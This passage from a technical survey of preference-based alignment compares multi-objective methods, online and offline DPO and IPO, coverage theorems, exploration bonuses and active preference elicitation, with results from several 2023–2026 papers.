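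Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced RACO, which looks for such steps, in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. It adds a correction to the weighted gradient in favor of the objective that would otherwise lose out, and limits the correction so that it doesn't override the user's weights. With a correction strength of 0.4, the step in this example becomes about $(0.99, 1.51)$, which reduces both losses. RACO is fully offline and has no reward model, but it needs labels for every objective.

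RACO can't help with a conflicting pair in isolation, because the two gradients are exactly opposite and no direction improves both objectives. Chen and colleagues also prove that the gradient of the weighted loss is zero wherever RACO converges. Any advantage must therefore come from learning faster or from reaching a different solution among several.

A test of RACO used 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries. Each pair had one label for quality and another that always preferred the shorter summary, and the two labels conflicted in 60% of pairs. With both a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary loss weighting usually improved the objective with more weight and worsened the other, while RACO improved both. The methods used the same data and objective weights, so the update rule must explain the difference.

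This result doesn't show that RACO found better compromises on pairs where the objectives conflict. For each objective, the measure averages $\sigma(\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi(y_l\mid x))$ over held-out pairs. On conflicting pairs, the values for the two objectives always add up to 1, so a gain on one is an equal loss on the other. If both averages rise, the net improvement must come from pairs where the objectives agree, and RACO evidently learned more from those.

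The BeaverTails experiment is more informative because it evaluated newly written answers. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those of two other methods across four models, giving priority to harmlessness. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won 53% to 77% of comparisons in each of the eight pairings of model and rival method. With equal weights it won 47% to 71%, and with a helpfulness weight of 0.2 it won only 43% in one pairing. Chen and colleagues tuned the correction strength for each model family, from 0.4 to 0.8. The method seems useful, especially when the weights are uneven, but its advantage isn't consistent.

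**Limits of weighted sums.** A weighted sum can rank a compromise last even when the data contain it and the reward models score it correctly, as in the earlier example with scores of $(10,0)$, $(0,10)$ and $(4,4)$. With equal weights and reference probabilities, the trained policy gives the balanced answer 16% of the time when $\beta = 1$, but only about once in 44,000 times when $\beta = 0.1$. Requiring an average harmlessness of 4 doesn't help, because the policy can meet that requirement without the balanced answer by giving the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%, which averages $(6,4)$. Developers can instead score each answer by the lower of its two scores, which gives the balanced answer 4 and the others 0, but this only makes sense if the two scales are comparable.

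To test for this cause, researchers would keep the candidate answers and their scores fixed and change only how training combines the scores. None of the experiments described here does this, so the argument that weighted sums cause poor fronts rests on mathematics. Answer C from the start of the section wouldn't have this problem, because its scores of $(8,8)$ give a weighted reward of 8, while A and B each get 5.5 with equal weights.

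### Choosing which weights to train on

A single model that accepts any weighting of the objectives can also do badly on some weightings because it was trained on them too little. Lee and colleagues address this with a method, MAESTRO, in which each prompt starts with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful," and reinforcement learning rewards the model for its weighted score. During training, an adversary chooses the weights, shifting toward those where the model's weighted reward is lowest.

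The adversary draws weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which can concentrate on balanced weights, on extreme ones or on one objective. Of three fixed distributions, the one concentrated on balanced weights was the best for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humor and helpfulness. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both tasks.

These are the results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, averaged over five runs:

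| Method | Hypervolume | Lowest weighted reward | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups (merges models trained on mixed rewards) | 9.48 | 0.41 | 18.8 or more |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 20.1 |
| Panacea (one model, fixed distribution of weights) | 7.72 | 0.32 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 9.0 |

On Reddit summaries, MAESTRO's hypervolume was almost the same as Bone Soups' (1.478 against 1.470), and its lowest weighted reward was worse. Lee and colleagues explain that the two objectives in this task hardly conflict. Rewards-in-Context did worse than Rewarded Soups on this task but better in Yang and colleagues' own tests on HH-RLHF, so rankings of these methods depend a lot on the dataset and on who ran the comparison.

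MAESTRO stayed ahead under the new reward models that made Rewards-in-Context collapse, which suggests it hadn't just exploited errors in the original ones. But it generates new answers and scores them with fixed reward models, so it adds no human judgments. A low weighted reward may also mean that good answers are impossible at those weights, and then extra training there is wasted.

### Predicting which objectives need a user control

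Before building any of this, a developer might ask whether two objectives conflict enough to need a control. Tsoi and Dönmez tested two predictors that are available before preference training. One is the share of stored pairs in which the objectives favor different answers. The other is the correlation between the two objectives' scores on answers that the reference model writes. They then trained MODPO models at several weights and checked when both objectives improved over the reference model:

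| Objective paired with helpfulness | Score correlation | Conflicting pairs | Weights where both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 0.98 | 3% | All |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 0.91 | 7% | All |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 0.10 | 20% | 2 of 5 |
| HelpSteer: longer answers | −0.16 | 23% | Only 0.9 |
| HelpSteer: shorter answers | 0.16 | 77% | None |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 0.85 | 18% | None |
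| UltraFeedback: instruction-following | 0.88 | 16% | None |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 0.81 | 19% | None |

The predictors worked well on HelpSteer, which has human ratings. Correctness and helpfulness improved together, so users would gain nothing from a control that trades one against the other, but helpfulness and brevity did have to be traded off. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings, high correlations led to the wrong prediction that both objectives would improve.

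Much of the apparent conflict on UltraFeedback came from the trained models' very repetitive answers, which were up to about 970 words long. When Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated answers from the same models with repetition blocked, the UltraFeedback answers became 59% shorter and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, while HelpSteer scores barely changed. The experiment can't show whether the new answers are better or the reward model just penalizes repetition. With only one training run per setting, the predictors are better for choosing which pairs of objectives to test than for deciding which controls to offer. Checking for repetitive answers is easy and worth doing before blaming a poor front on the data or the training method.

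## Fresh responses and fresh labels during training

The usual remedy for gaps in a fixed dataset is to keep collecting data while the model trains. The argument for it has four steps:

1. A fixed dataset contains too few of the responses that the trained policy will go on to write.
2. As the policy improves, its own responses become more useful to train on than the stored ones.
3. New judgments on those responses correct the reward where the stored labels led it astray.
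4. Training on fresh responses with fresh labels therefore does better than training on a fixed dataset.

The conclusion holds only if the fresh responses and the fresh labels are both good. A policy may generate thousands of new responses that all express the same value, and a new judge may repeat the old one's mistakes. Most experiments change the responses and the labels together, so they can't show which helped, although the best-known comparison changed only the responses.

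### New responses, old labels

Tang and colleagues used four preference datasets covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat (from Chat Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers). For each dataset, they trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to stand in for human judgment and used it to relabel the stored pairs. The policies had 770 million parameters and were all trained with IPO's squared loss.

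The offline policies trained directly on the relabeled pairs. For the online policies, Tang and colleagues trained a smaller judge, also with 770 million parameters, on the same pairs. At each of 4,000 training steps, the policy generated 32 new pairs of responses and the smaller judge labeled the better response in each pair. Each online policy therefore trained on 128,000 new pairs, but all their labels came from a judge trained on the old labels.

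At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more often against a fixed opponent, as judged by the 11-billion-parameter model. Their peak performance was also higher on all four tasks, though only slightly for Chat Arena and harmlessness. Tuning doesn't explain their advantage, since the offline results pooled many settings and the online results used only one.

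The smaller judge became less accurate as the policy moved away from the stored data, which supports the case for fresh labels. But online training performed better even with this judge.

### The shuffling test

If the online policies did better because they saw a wider range of responses, an offline policy trained on the same responses should do equally well. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving everything the online run generated, including the smaller judge's choices, and training a new policy on it offline. Training on the data in its original order reproduces the online run almost exactly. Shuffling the data keeps the same prompts, responses and labels, but the policy no longer sees each response at the point in training when it would have written it.

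Shuffling removed most of the advantage on most tasks, leaving the policy little better than the ordinary offline one. On Chat Arena, however, the policy trained on shuffled data came much closer to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the responses don't have to come from exactly the current policy.

Better responses didn't help much either. Tang and colleagues generated pairs from the final online policy, which wrote much better answers than the starting model, and had the 11-billion-parameter model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly. Training worked better on pairs in which at least one response came from the starting model.

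One plausible reason is that comparing two responses changes a model's behavior most directly when the model is likely to write them. If it would almost never write either, training mainly adjusts the ratio between two tiny probabilities. The offline policies learned to tell preferred from rejected responses in the stored data with 60% to 70% accuracy. The online policies stayed slightly below 50% on that test but still wrote better answers.

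Two results limit how far the shuffling test generalizes. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a loss that imitates the better response in each pair, shuffled data did about as well as online training. With larger policies, of up to 11 billion parameters, the gap between shuffled and online data shrank substantially on two of three tasks, while the gap between ordinary offline and online training shrank more slowly. For larger models, the choice of training responses may matter more than the main result suggests, and their order may matter less.

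### What the coverage theorems add

The shuffling result is compatible with Song and colleagues' theorems, even though they trace DPO's weakness to poor coverage of responses. The theorems show that low error on a dataset can't rule out a disastrous policy if the dataset leaves some responses out. Global coverage would rule it out, but adding 128,000 pairs doesn't come close to providing that. The experiment shows that a moderate increase in coverage is not enough, at least for small models trained with IPO.

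The theorems also can't explain an effect of data order, because they describe policies that fit a dataset well, and a dataset's total loss is the same in any order. An explanation of the shuffling result has to involve how the policy changes during training.

The formula for IPO's best policy guarantees only a win rate of at least $\tfrac12 - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ against $\mu$, the policy that supplied the data. With $\beta = 0.1$, this guarantee is already zero when $\mu$ is 5 nats from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Tang and colleagues read the formula as implying that the best policy should improve on any $\mu$, so they see the poor results from the final policy's responses as another failure of theory. They suspect that the prediction fails because $\mu$ gives most responses almost no probability.

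### How each round can improve the next

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed theory of why collecting both fresh responses and fresh labels helps. They study a simple form of online DPO. In each round, the current policy generates $n$ pairs of responses, a labeler picks the better response in each pair, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch alone. Every round measures drift from the same original reference policy.

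The policies have the form $\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta^\top\phi(x,y)}$, where $\phi$ is a list of known features and $\theta$ gives each feature a weight. Let $s$ be the distance between the current weights and the best ones. The coverage coefficient $C(s)$ is the largest ratio of how much the features vary under the best policy to how much they vary under some policy within distance $s$ of it. It equals 1 when $s = 0$ and can be as large as $e^{2s}$. A high value means the policy rarely generates pairs of responses that differ in the ways that matter.

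Up to constants and logarithms, the distance after round $k+1$ satisfies

$$s_{k+1}^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{a\,C(s_k)}{n},$$

where $a$ collects everything that doesn't change between rounds. If the first batch is large enough to bring the policy closer to the best one, the next batch comes from a policy with better coverage. That batch gives a smaller error, which improves coverage again. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

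For example, suppose $C(s) = e^{2s}$, the policy starts at a distance of 3, and $a/n = 0.01$. The last column shows the distance if the same total number of comparisons had all come from the starting policy:

| Round | Coverage coefficient when sampling | Distance after training, online | Distance after training, offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 56 | 0.75 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 0.21 | 1.16 |
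| 4 | 1.5 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

The offline learner would need about 315 batches to match the online learner's result after five rounds. If the batches were less than 45% as large, however, the bound after the first round would be no better than the starting distance, and the online learner might never start to improve.

The offline column follows from a lower bound for all offline methods, which learn only from the starting policy's pairs. Kim and colleagues construct a family of problems in which the best policy gives all responses similar probabilities, but the starting policy almost never produces some of them. To do well on all of these problems, an offline method needs at least roughly $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, where $\varepsilon$ is the target distance and $C$ is the coverage coefficient at the start. This is a worst case, and a starting policy with decent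 coverage has much less to gain from going online.

### How much the theory promises

Kim and colleagues describe the difference as exponential, because online DPO replaces a factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$ with a factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. This is true only of the part of the cost that comes from poor coverage. If $R$ is the greatest possible starting distance, the full totals are

$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{online}} \approx \max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}.$$

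The term $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ remains because individual choices are noisy, however good the responses are. With $C = 10{,}000$ and $R = 5$, and ignoring constants, the totals are:

| Target distance | Offline comparisons | Online comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 million | 39,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 million | 250,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 billion | 25 million |

Online training needs 400 times fewer comparisons in each of the last two rows. This reduction can't exceed a factor of $C/R^2$. Once it reaches that limit, both methods need 100 times as much data for a tenfold gain in accuracy.

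The result requires that all choices come from one true reward under the Bradley-Terry model. The labeler must follow that reward, with no errors beyond the randomness already in the Bradley-Terry model, since Kim and colleagues note that the policy otherwise converges to the labeler's preferences. The known features must also be able to express the best policy, and that policy's responses must vary in every feature.

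The first batch must also be large, but the theorem can't be used to choose its size in practice. With 100 features and $C = 10{,}000$, the constants that the paper spells out already put each batch above $10^{11}$ comparisons. The theorem is useful for showing how the number of comparisons grows and for deciding when to collect them. In the example above, halving the distance from 3 takes about 6 times as many comparisons as halving it from 1, because coverage is poor at the start. Halving it from 0.1 takes about 17 times as many as from 1, because high precision requires many comparisons. A team that can vary its batch sizes should therefore collect the most labels early and late in training.

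### A designed sampler that needs two rounds

Kim and colleagues also show that a carefully chosen set of responses can provide much of the benefit of repeated rounds. Their sampler takes half its data from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution. Developers compute the fixed distribution before training, using optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics about choosing measurements that leave the least uncertainty.

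For each prompt, the calculation first finds the mix of responses that minimizes the largest uncertainty about any response's reward relative to the average. It then chooses how often to use each prompt, so that the comparisons measure every direction in feature space. One round with this mixture gives the policy good coverage, and a second round makes it accurate. An earlier exploration method by Xiong and colleagues needed about $d$ rounds instead of two, where $d$ is the number of features. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ and does not depend on a coverage coefficient.

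So a better choice of stored responses can replace most of the rounds, although the second round still needs labels on the new policy's responses. Applying the sampler to a language model would be hard because developers would have to know which features determine people's preferences and solve a design problem for every prompt. The responses with the most informative features might also be ones that a competent model would never produce. Still, the idea resembles asking a model for deliberately different answers, which improved coverage of value differences in Zhang and colleagues' experiments without solving a design problem.

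### Whether the theory explains the shuffling result

The theory mostly doesn't explain Tang and colleagues' results. In the setting that Kim and colleagues study, the DPO loss has a single minimum, which training can reach from any starting point and with the data in any order. The shuffled dataset contains all the late batches, which are the most informative according to the theory, so a learner that fitted the whole dataset should do nearly as well as the online one. Responses from the final online policy should also be good training data, but in Tang and colleagues' experiments they were among the worst.

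Kim and colleagues' theory better fits the exceptions, where shuffled data came close to online data. This happened on Chat Arena, under the imitation loss, and increasingly with larger policies. Online training probably has both a statistical advantage, because a better policy generates more informative pairs, and an optimization advantage, because small networks learn best from responses they might currently generate. The theory covers only the statistical advantage. Tang and colleagues' main result is mostly about optimization, because their online run added no new judgments to which a statistical theory could apply.

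### Fresh responses with no labels

Song and colleagues use fresh responses in another way. Their method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), gives DPO the safeguard that protects RLHF in the vinegar example, which is a KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples. It applies the DPO loss to stored pairs, samples new responses from the current policy, and uses them only to estimate the penalty:

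$$\min_\pi\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Nobody judges the new responses, and HyPO needs no reward model. Song and colleagues compared it with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, over three runs each:

| Model size | Method | GPT-4 win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
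| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO improved the summaries while staying closer to the reference policy. On general chat with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers, from 26.0% to 30.7%, while DPO raised it to 28.4%. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it nearly unchanged at 8.09.

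These gains came without new information about preferences, so part of the benefit of online training is just better control of drift. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, which also uses a reward model to score the new responses. The KL divergences of 27 and 49 are also still large, so the penalty reduces drift but doesn't prevent it.

### Iterative RLHF and deliberate exploration

Sampling from the current policy gives comparisons between responses the policy already tends to write. Iterative RLHF with exploration also samples responses that are expected to be informative. In the version by Xiong and colleagues, each pair has one response from each of two policies. The main policy is the best one given all the data so far. The second, called the enhancer, differs from the main policy in ways the data cover poorly. A limit on KL divergence keeps the enhancer from moving further from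 the main policy than the expected information justifies.

The reference policy can serve as the enhancer if the stored data have good coverage. Xiong and colleagues prove that choosing an enhancer for its uncertainty removes the need for coverage. About $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons are then enough when the reward is linear in $d$ known features. Nobody can compute this uncertainty exactly for a neural network, so developers use substitutes. The Claude team paired models from different points in training, and the Llama 2 team also varied the sampling temperature. Developers can also draw several responses and keep the one with the highest predicted reward.

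Xiong and colleagues tested the simpler version, with the reference policy as the enhancer, at an equal label budget. Offline DPO had 77,000 stored comparisons. The iterative method started with 25,000 of these and collected another 52,000 over three rounds. A 13-billion-parameter reward model supplied all the labels and also scored the final policies, which had 3 billion parameters. The third method below generated new responses in several steps, but scored them with a reward model fitted to the stored labels:

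| Method | Fresh labels | Reward | GPT-4 score against offline DPO | Same, on prompts from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | No | 2.15 | 50% | 50% |
| Multi-step sampling with stored-label reward | No | 2.59 | 57% | 60% |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 2.67 | 65% | 59% |

The GPT-4 scores count ties as half a win, and each comes from only 100 prompts. Fresh responses without fresh labels produced about 85% of the improvement in reward. This is some of the clearest evidence that much of the online advantage doesn't require new labels, although the simulated labeler was perfectly consistent and may have been unusually easy to imitate from stored choices. Longer answers may also account for some of the extra reward, since average length rose from 161 to 263 over the three rounds of iterative DPO, compared with 241 for offline DPO.

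**When exploration is necessary.** Any method that learns about a response only after the policy generates it will have trouble when an excellent response is rare. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which an iterative form of Nash learning makes no real progress until the number of samples is around $e^{1/(4\beta)}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.01$, the method has at least a 50% chance of still being far from the best policy after 9 billion samples. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives only 12 samples, so the result has little bearing on training with a strong KL penalty.

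An exploration bonus is one remedy. Nan and colleagues describe an earlier method, XPO, that adds a term to the DPO loss:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\sum_i \log \pi(y'_i\mid x_i),$$

where each $y'_i$ is a response written by the reference policy. Minimizing the extra term makes those familiar responses less likely, so probability moves to others and the next round is more likely to include something new. The DPO loss then penalizes whatever labelers reject. For Nash learning, Nan and colleagues instead train an opponent that seeks out responses the data cover poorly. A practical version did better than the alternatives they tried on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

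Wu and colleagues prove that an online learner can use its current best estimate, with no exploration bonus, and that its total shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This is compatible with the previous result, despite the apparent conflict, because the bound, like their offline one, grows exponentially in $1/\beta$. Ordinary sampling is enough when the KL penalty is strong, but under a weak penalty the best policy may depend on responses that ordinary sampling would take far too long to find.

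### Repeated rounds can exaggerate a preference

Sampling from a policy as it improves changes the responses that each response is compared with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyzes this for IPO, whose best policy raises a response's log-probability in proportion to its average win rate against the sampled responses. Chen, He and colleagues prove there that, for a common kind of preference, sampling better responses more often makes the trained policy more extreme.

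Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, and both nearly always beat a large number of poor answers. When 90% of the samples are poor, the average win rates of A and B differ by only about 1 percentage point. IPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and equal reference probabilities then gives A odds of about 1.1 to 1 over B. Once the policy generates only A and B, the difference grows to 10 points and the odds to 2.7 to 1. A's share of the two answers therefore rises from about 52% to 73%, even though people's preferences have not changed.

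Some developers also replace the reference policy with the newest model after each round, which compounds the effect. The odds of A then multiply by 2.7 each round, and after five rounds the model gives A more than 99% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that when updates are aggressive and most samples come from the current policy, such loops can collapse onto a few responses, or oscillate forever if preferences are circular. They also identify settings that guarantee stability.

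Keeping the original reference policy removes the compounding. Kim and colleagues recommend this for online DPO, and *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) includes it in its definition of online RLHF. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a method that measured drift from the previous policy (REBEL) peaked at a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A corrected version reached 44.1% in the fifth round and was still improving.

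### Comparisons from 2026

In the largest of the recent comparisons, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained Gemma models with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, with one labelled pair of responses per prompt. In the offline version, the starting model wrote every pair, and the team fitted a reward model to the labels before training the policy against it. The policy still learned from newly generated responses, so the offline and online versions differ mainly in when the labels were collected.

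The online version updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. The best method also trained an ensemble to estimate how uncertain the reward was, and used that estimate to choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched offline training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that a million online labels would match a billion offline ones, but that is far outside the range they tested.

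Frequent updates weren't enough on their own, since earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small constant that favors every response used in training, whether or not it won. This probably works by countering the tendency of both responses in a pair to become less likely. They also tried online training without a reward model, which improved only modestly on offline RLHF. The tenfold saving therefore comes from the whole system, of which fresh labels are only one part.

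Kim and colleagues' own experiments had less comparable budgets. On Reddit summaries, online DPO received new labels in each of five rounds, while offline DPO made five passes over the first round's labels. Online DPO kept improving and offline DPO got worse after its first pass, but online DPO had also trained on five times as many labels by the end. On general chat with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, three online rounds reached a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 45.4%, against 41.3% for three offline passes. Offline DPO did better than the first online round (39.8%), and it scored higher than all three online rounds on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

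*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) provides a cleaner test of equal budgets, though outside language. It used DPO to improve a model that predicts protein structures, and allowed each method the same number of calls to an exact scorer. With 100 calls, online and offline DPO did about equally well. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average accuracy score of 0.708 out of 1, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 regardless of the number of calls. This fits the theory that online training needs enough data to get started, but the test involved a single protein with a known structure, and nothing comparable exists for people's values.

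The quality of fresh labels depends on the judge. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained a small model to label preferences for a stronger one. The paper warns that using the small model to label the stronger model's new responses may work poorly unless developers keep updating it, because those responses differ from the ones it learned from.

*AERO* (2026) divides the work. An ensemble of reward models labels the pairs on which its members agree, and a more reliable source labels the rest. The policy learns from both kinds of label, but the ensemble learns only from the reliable ones, since training it on its own guesses would gradually corrupt it. (Choosing which pairs deserve a label is hard, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that simple random choice is a strong competitor.)

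These experiments used fairly small models, and all of them simulated the labeler or used an automatic scorer. Asghari and colleagues simulated the labeler with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which drew every choice from one reward function under the Bradley-Terry model. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that fresh data help a policy learn one consistent set of preferences, but almost no evidence about conflicting preferences.

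### Values that the policy never expresses

Fresh responses come from the policy, so they leave out the kinds of answers it doesn't produce. Zhao and colleagues argue that online preference training in general mostly reshapes what a model already does, because it "remains constrained by what the learner actually produces."

Suppose a model gives grieving users secular advice and mentions faith once in 10,000 replies. If developers collect 50,000 new pairwise comparisons from it, about 10 will include a religious reply. That number may fall further during training, because each round rewards the best secular replies and the model produces them more often.

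Exploration bonuses are of limited help in producing responses that reflect uncommon values. XPO makes the reference policy's usual replies less likely, but this could raise the probability of unusual phrasing or nonsense as easily as that of a religious reply. Asghari and colleagues' system draws 16 responses to each prompt and uses uncertainty estimates to choose which two to compare. If one reply in 10,000 is religious, the chance that any of the 16 mentions faith is about 0.16%, and the system can choose only from the responses it has drawn. Asking the model directly for answers that reflect different values is more efficient and more reliable.

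### New labels from people whose choices are still pooled

Suppose again that 75% of people prefer answer A by 1 unit and 25% prefer B by 4. New anonymous labels from the same population will show the same 55% win rate for A as the stored ones, and more rounds will only make that estimate more precise. The coverage improvement theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes one reward behind all the choices.

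Online sampling can even reduce the evidence of disagreement. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often, half of the first round's pairs compare A with B. After training on the pooled reward with $\beta = 0.1$, the policy writes A 89% of the time, and only about 20% of the next round's pairs compare the two. Most of the others compare two versions of A. Developers can learn from these how to write the majority's favorite answer better, but people who strongly prefer B will spend most of their time judging answers they don't want.

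Collecting fresh labels gives developers another chance to record who made each choice and to show the same pair to many people, but weekly rounds of anonymous comparisons still lose that information.

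## Choosing which comparisons to ask for, and from whom

A team that collects fresh labels can choose which pairs of responses people compare. Most choices in a random batch are predictable, because people nearly always prefer a correct response to a garbled one. In active elicitation, a program keeps several candidate reward functions that fit the choices made so far and finds a pair of responses that they rank differently. It asks a person to choose, then gives more weight to the candidates that predicted the choice.

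### What makes a question informative

Suppose a user's weights on helpfulness and harmlessness are either $(0.75, 0.25)$ or $(0.25, 0.75)$, with equal probability. In the earlier example about cleaning products, the dangerous list A scored $(9,2)$, the bare warning B scored $(2,9)$ and the compromise C scored $(8,8)$.

Asking the user to compare A and B distinguishes the two candidate weightings. Under the first, A scores 3.5 higher than B and the user has a 97% chance of picking it. Under the second, A scores 3.5 lower and the chance is 3%. Bayes' rule multiplies each weighting's probability by the probability it gave to the user's actual choice, then rescales the results so that they sum to 100%. If the user picks A, the probability of the first weighting rises from 50% to 97%.

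Now compare C with a slightly worse answer D, which scores $(7,7)$. Both weightings put C ahead by 1 and predict that the user picks it 73% of the time, so either choice leaves the candidates at 50% each. A reworded copy of C would be just as useless, even though nobody could predict which copy the user would pick. Three common measures treat these pairs differently:

| Pair | Predictions for the first answer | Smaller average probability | Variance of predictions | Information gain |
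|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 97%, 3% | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.81 bits |
| C and D | 73%, 73% | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| C and its copy | 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Information gain is the uncertainty about the person's choice minus the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew which candidate was right. It is zero for the copies, even though they score as high as A and B on the first measure.

Asghari and colleagues use the variance across 100 reward networks to measure how informative a comparison is. One of their prompts asks whether a comment about water in food is positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." The networks had not yet learned from any labels, so their scores varied only because of their random starting weights. At the start of training, the method probably just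 favors pairs that differ in content.

Uncertainty about a pooled reward is different from disagreement between people. In the earlier example of a mild majority and a strongly opposed minority, all 100 networks would learn from enough anonymous choices that the majority's answer wins 55% of the time. The variance among their predictions would fall to zero, so the program would stop asking about the pair, even though people would be as divided as before. To keep asking useful questions about the disagreement, the program needs separate candidates for each person or group.

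### Choosing from recordings

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, choose comparisons from a fixed pool of recordings, mostly of simulated robots. A person watches two recorded segments and picks one. Several reward models score the segments in each possible pair, and the pair's disagreement score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of models that score the first segment higher. The policy then trains on the same recordings with the learned reward, so nobody has to run the robot.

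In a small maze, 5 random comparisons and 10 chosen ones were enough to approach the performance of a policy trained on the true reward for a million recorded steps. The main results, averaged over three runs, compare questions chosen by disagreement with random ones. A score of 100 matches training on the true reward:

| Task | Random questions | Chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 |
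| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 |

Shin and colleagues conclude that choosing questions by disagreement between separate models beat random choice on all five tasks, but random choice did better on merging traffic. Choosing this way also depends on a good estimate of uncertainty. When they replaced the separate models with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network, the chosen questions usually did worse than random ones.

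Learning from a pool of recordings can produce behavior that no single recording shows in full. The method learned from 1,000 recordings of random movements to keep a pole upright for an average of 111 out of 200 steps, compared with 23 in the recordings. Most of the labels came from the true reward, but six people also provided labels in a pilot study. With their labels, the best version scored 122.6 on the medium maze, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. Combining the six people's labels worked better than using most individuals' labels alone, but all six were teaching the same goal.

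A team can still only ask for comparisons between responses in its pool. If those responses all express the same values, the team would first have to add contrasting ones, for example by negatively correlated sampling.

### Benchmarks where the reward hardly matters

Shin and colleagues also tested whether policies trained on D4RL, a popular collection of recorded control tasks, need a correct reward. They replaced every reward with zero or with the dataset's average, then trained again. On 12 of the 17 datasets, the loss in performance was below their 20% threshold. On five running and hopping datasets, policies trained with the average reward did better than those trained with the true one.

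With all rewards set to zero, Shin and colleagues' training algorithm imitates the recordings, which works well if an expert made them. A high score on expert recordings is therefore little evidence that a method has learned what people want. This weakens much of the evidence for offline preference methods, especially when a paper reports only final scores. The reward matters more when the recordings are random or mix many tasks, so Shin and colleagues used five such datasets for their main tests. One of them, the running robot with random movements, only just reached the threshold.

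Teams working on language models could run a similar check by retraining with shuffled preference labels. If the model improves almost as much, most of the gain comes from the stored responses rather than from people's choices.

### Asking about simulated events

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ask people about events that never happened. Their method, Sim-OPRL, has three steps:

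1. Learn from the recordings how the world responds to actions.
2. Fit several reward models to the labels so far and train a policy for each one inside the learned world.
3. Find the two policies whose simulated behavior the reward models disagree about most, ask a person to compare a run from each, and update the reward models.

The method is optimistic about rewards, meaning that it includes any policy that is best under some plausible reward. It also penalizes policies for entering situations that the recordings rarely cover. Without this pessimism about the world, people might spend their time judging events that could never occur.

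Because the questions concern only policies that might be best, the theory no longer requires the stored pairs to cover the reward well, but the learned world model must still be accurate. If $\epsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall and $\epsilon_T$ is the part caused by errors in that model, the number of questions grows as $1/(\epsilon-\epsilon_T)^2$. With $\epsilon = 20$, raising $\epsilon_T$ from 10 to 15 quadruples the number of questions.

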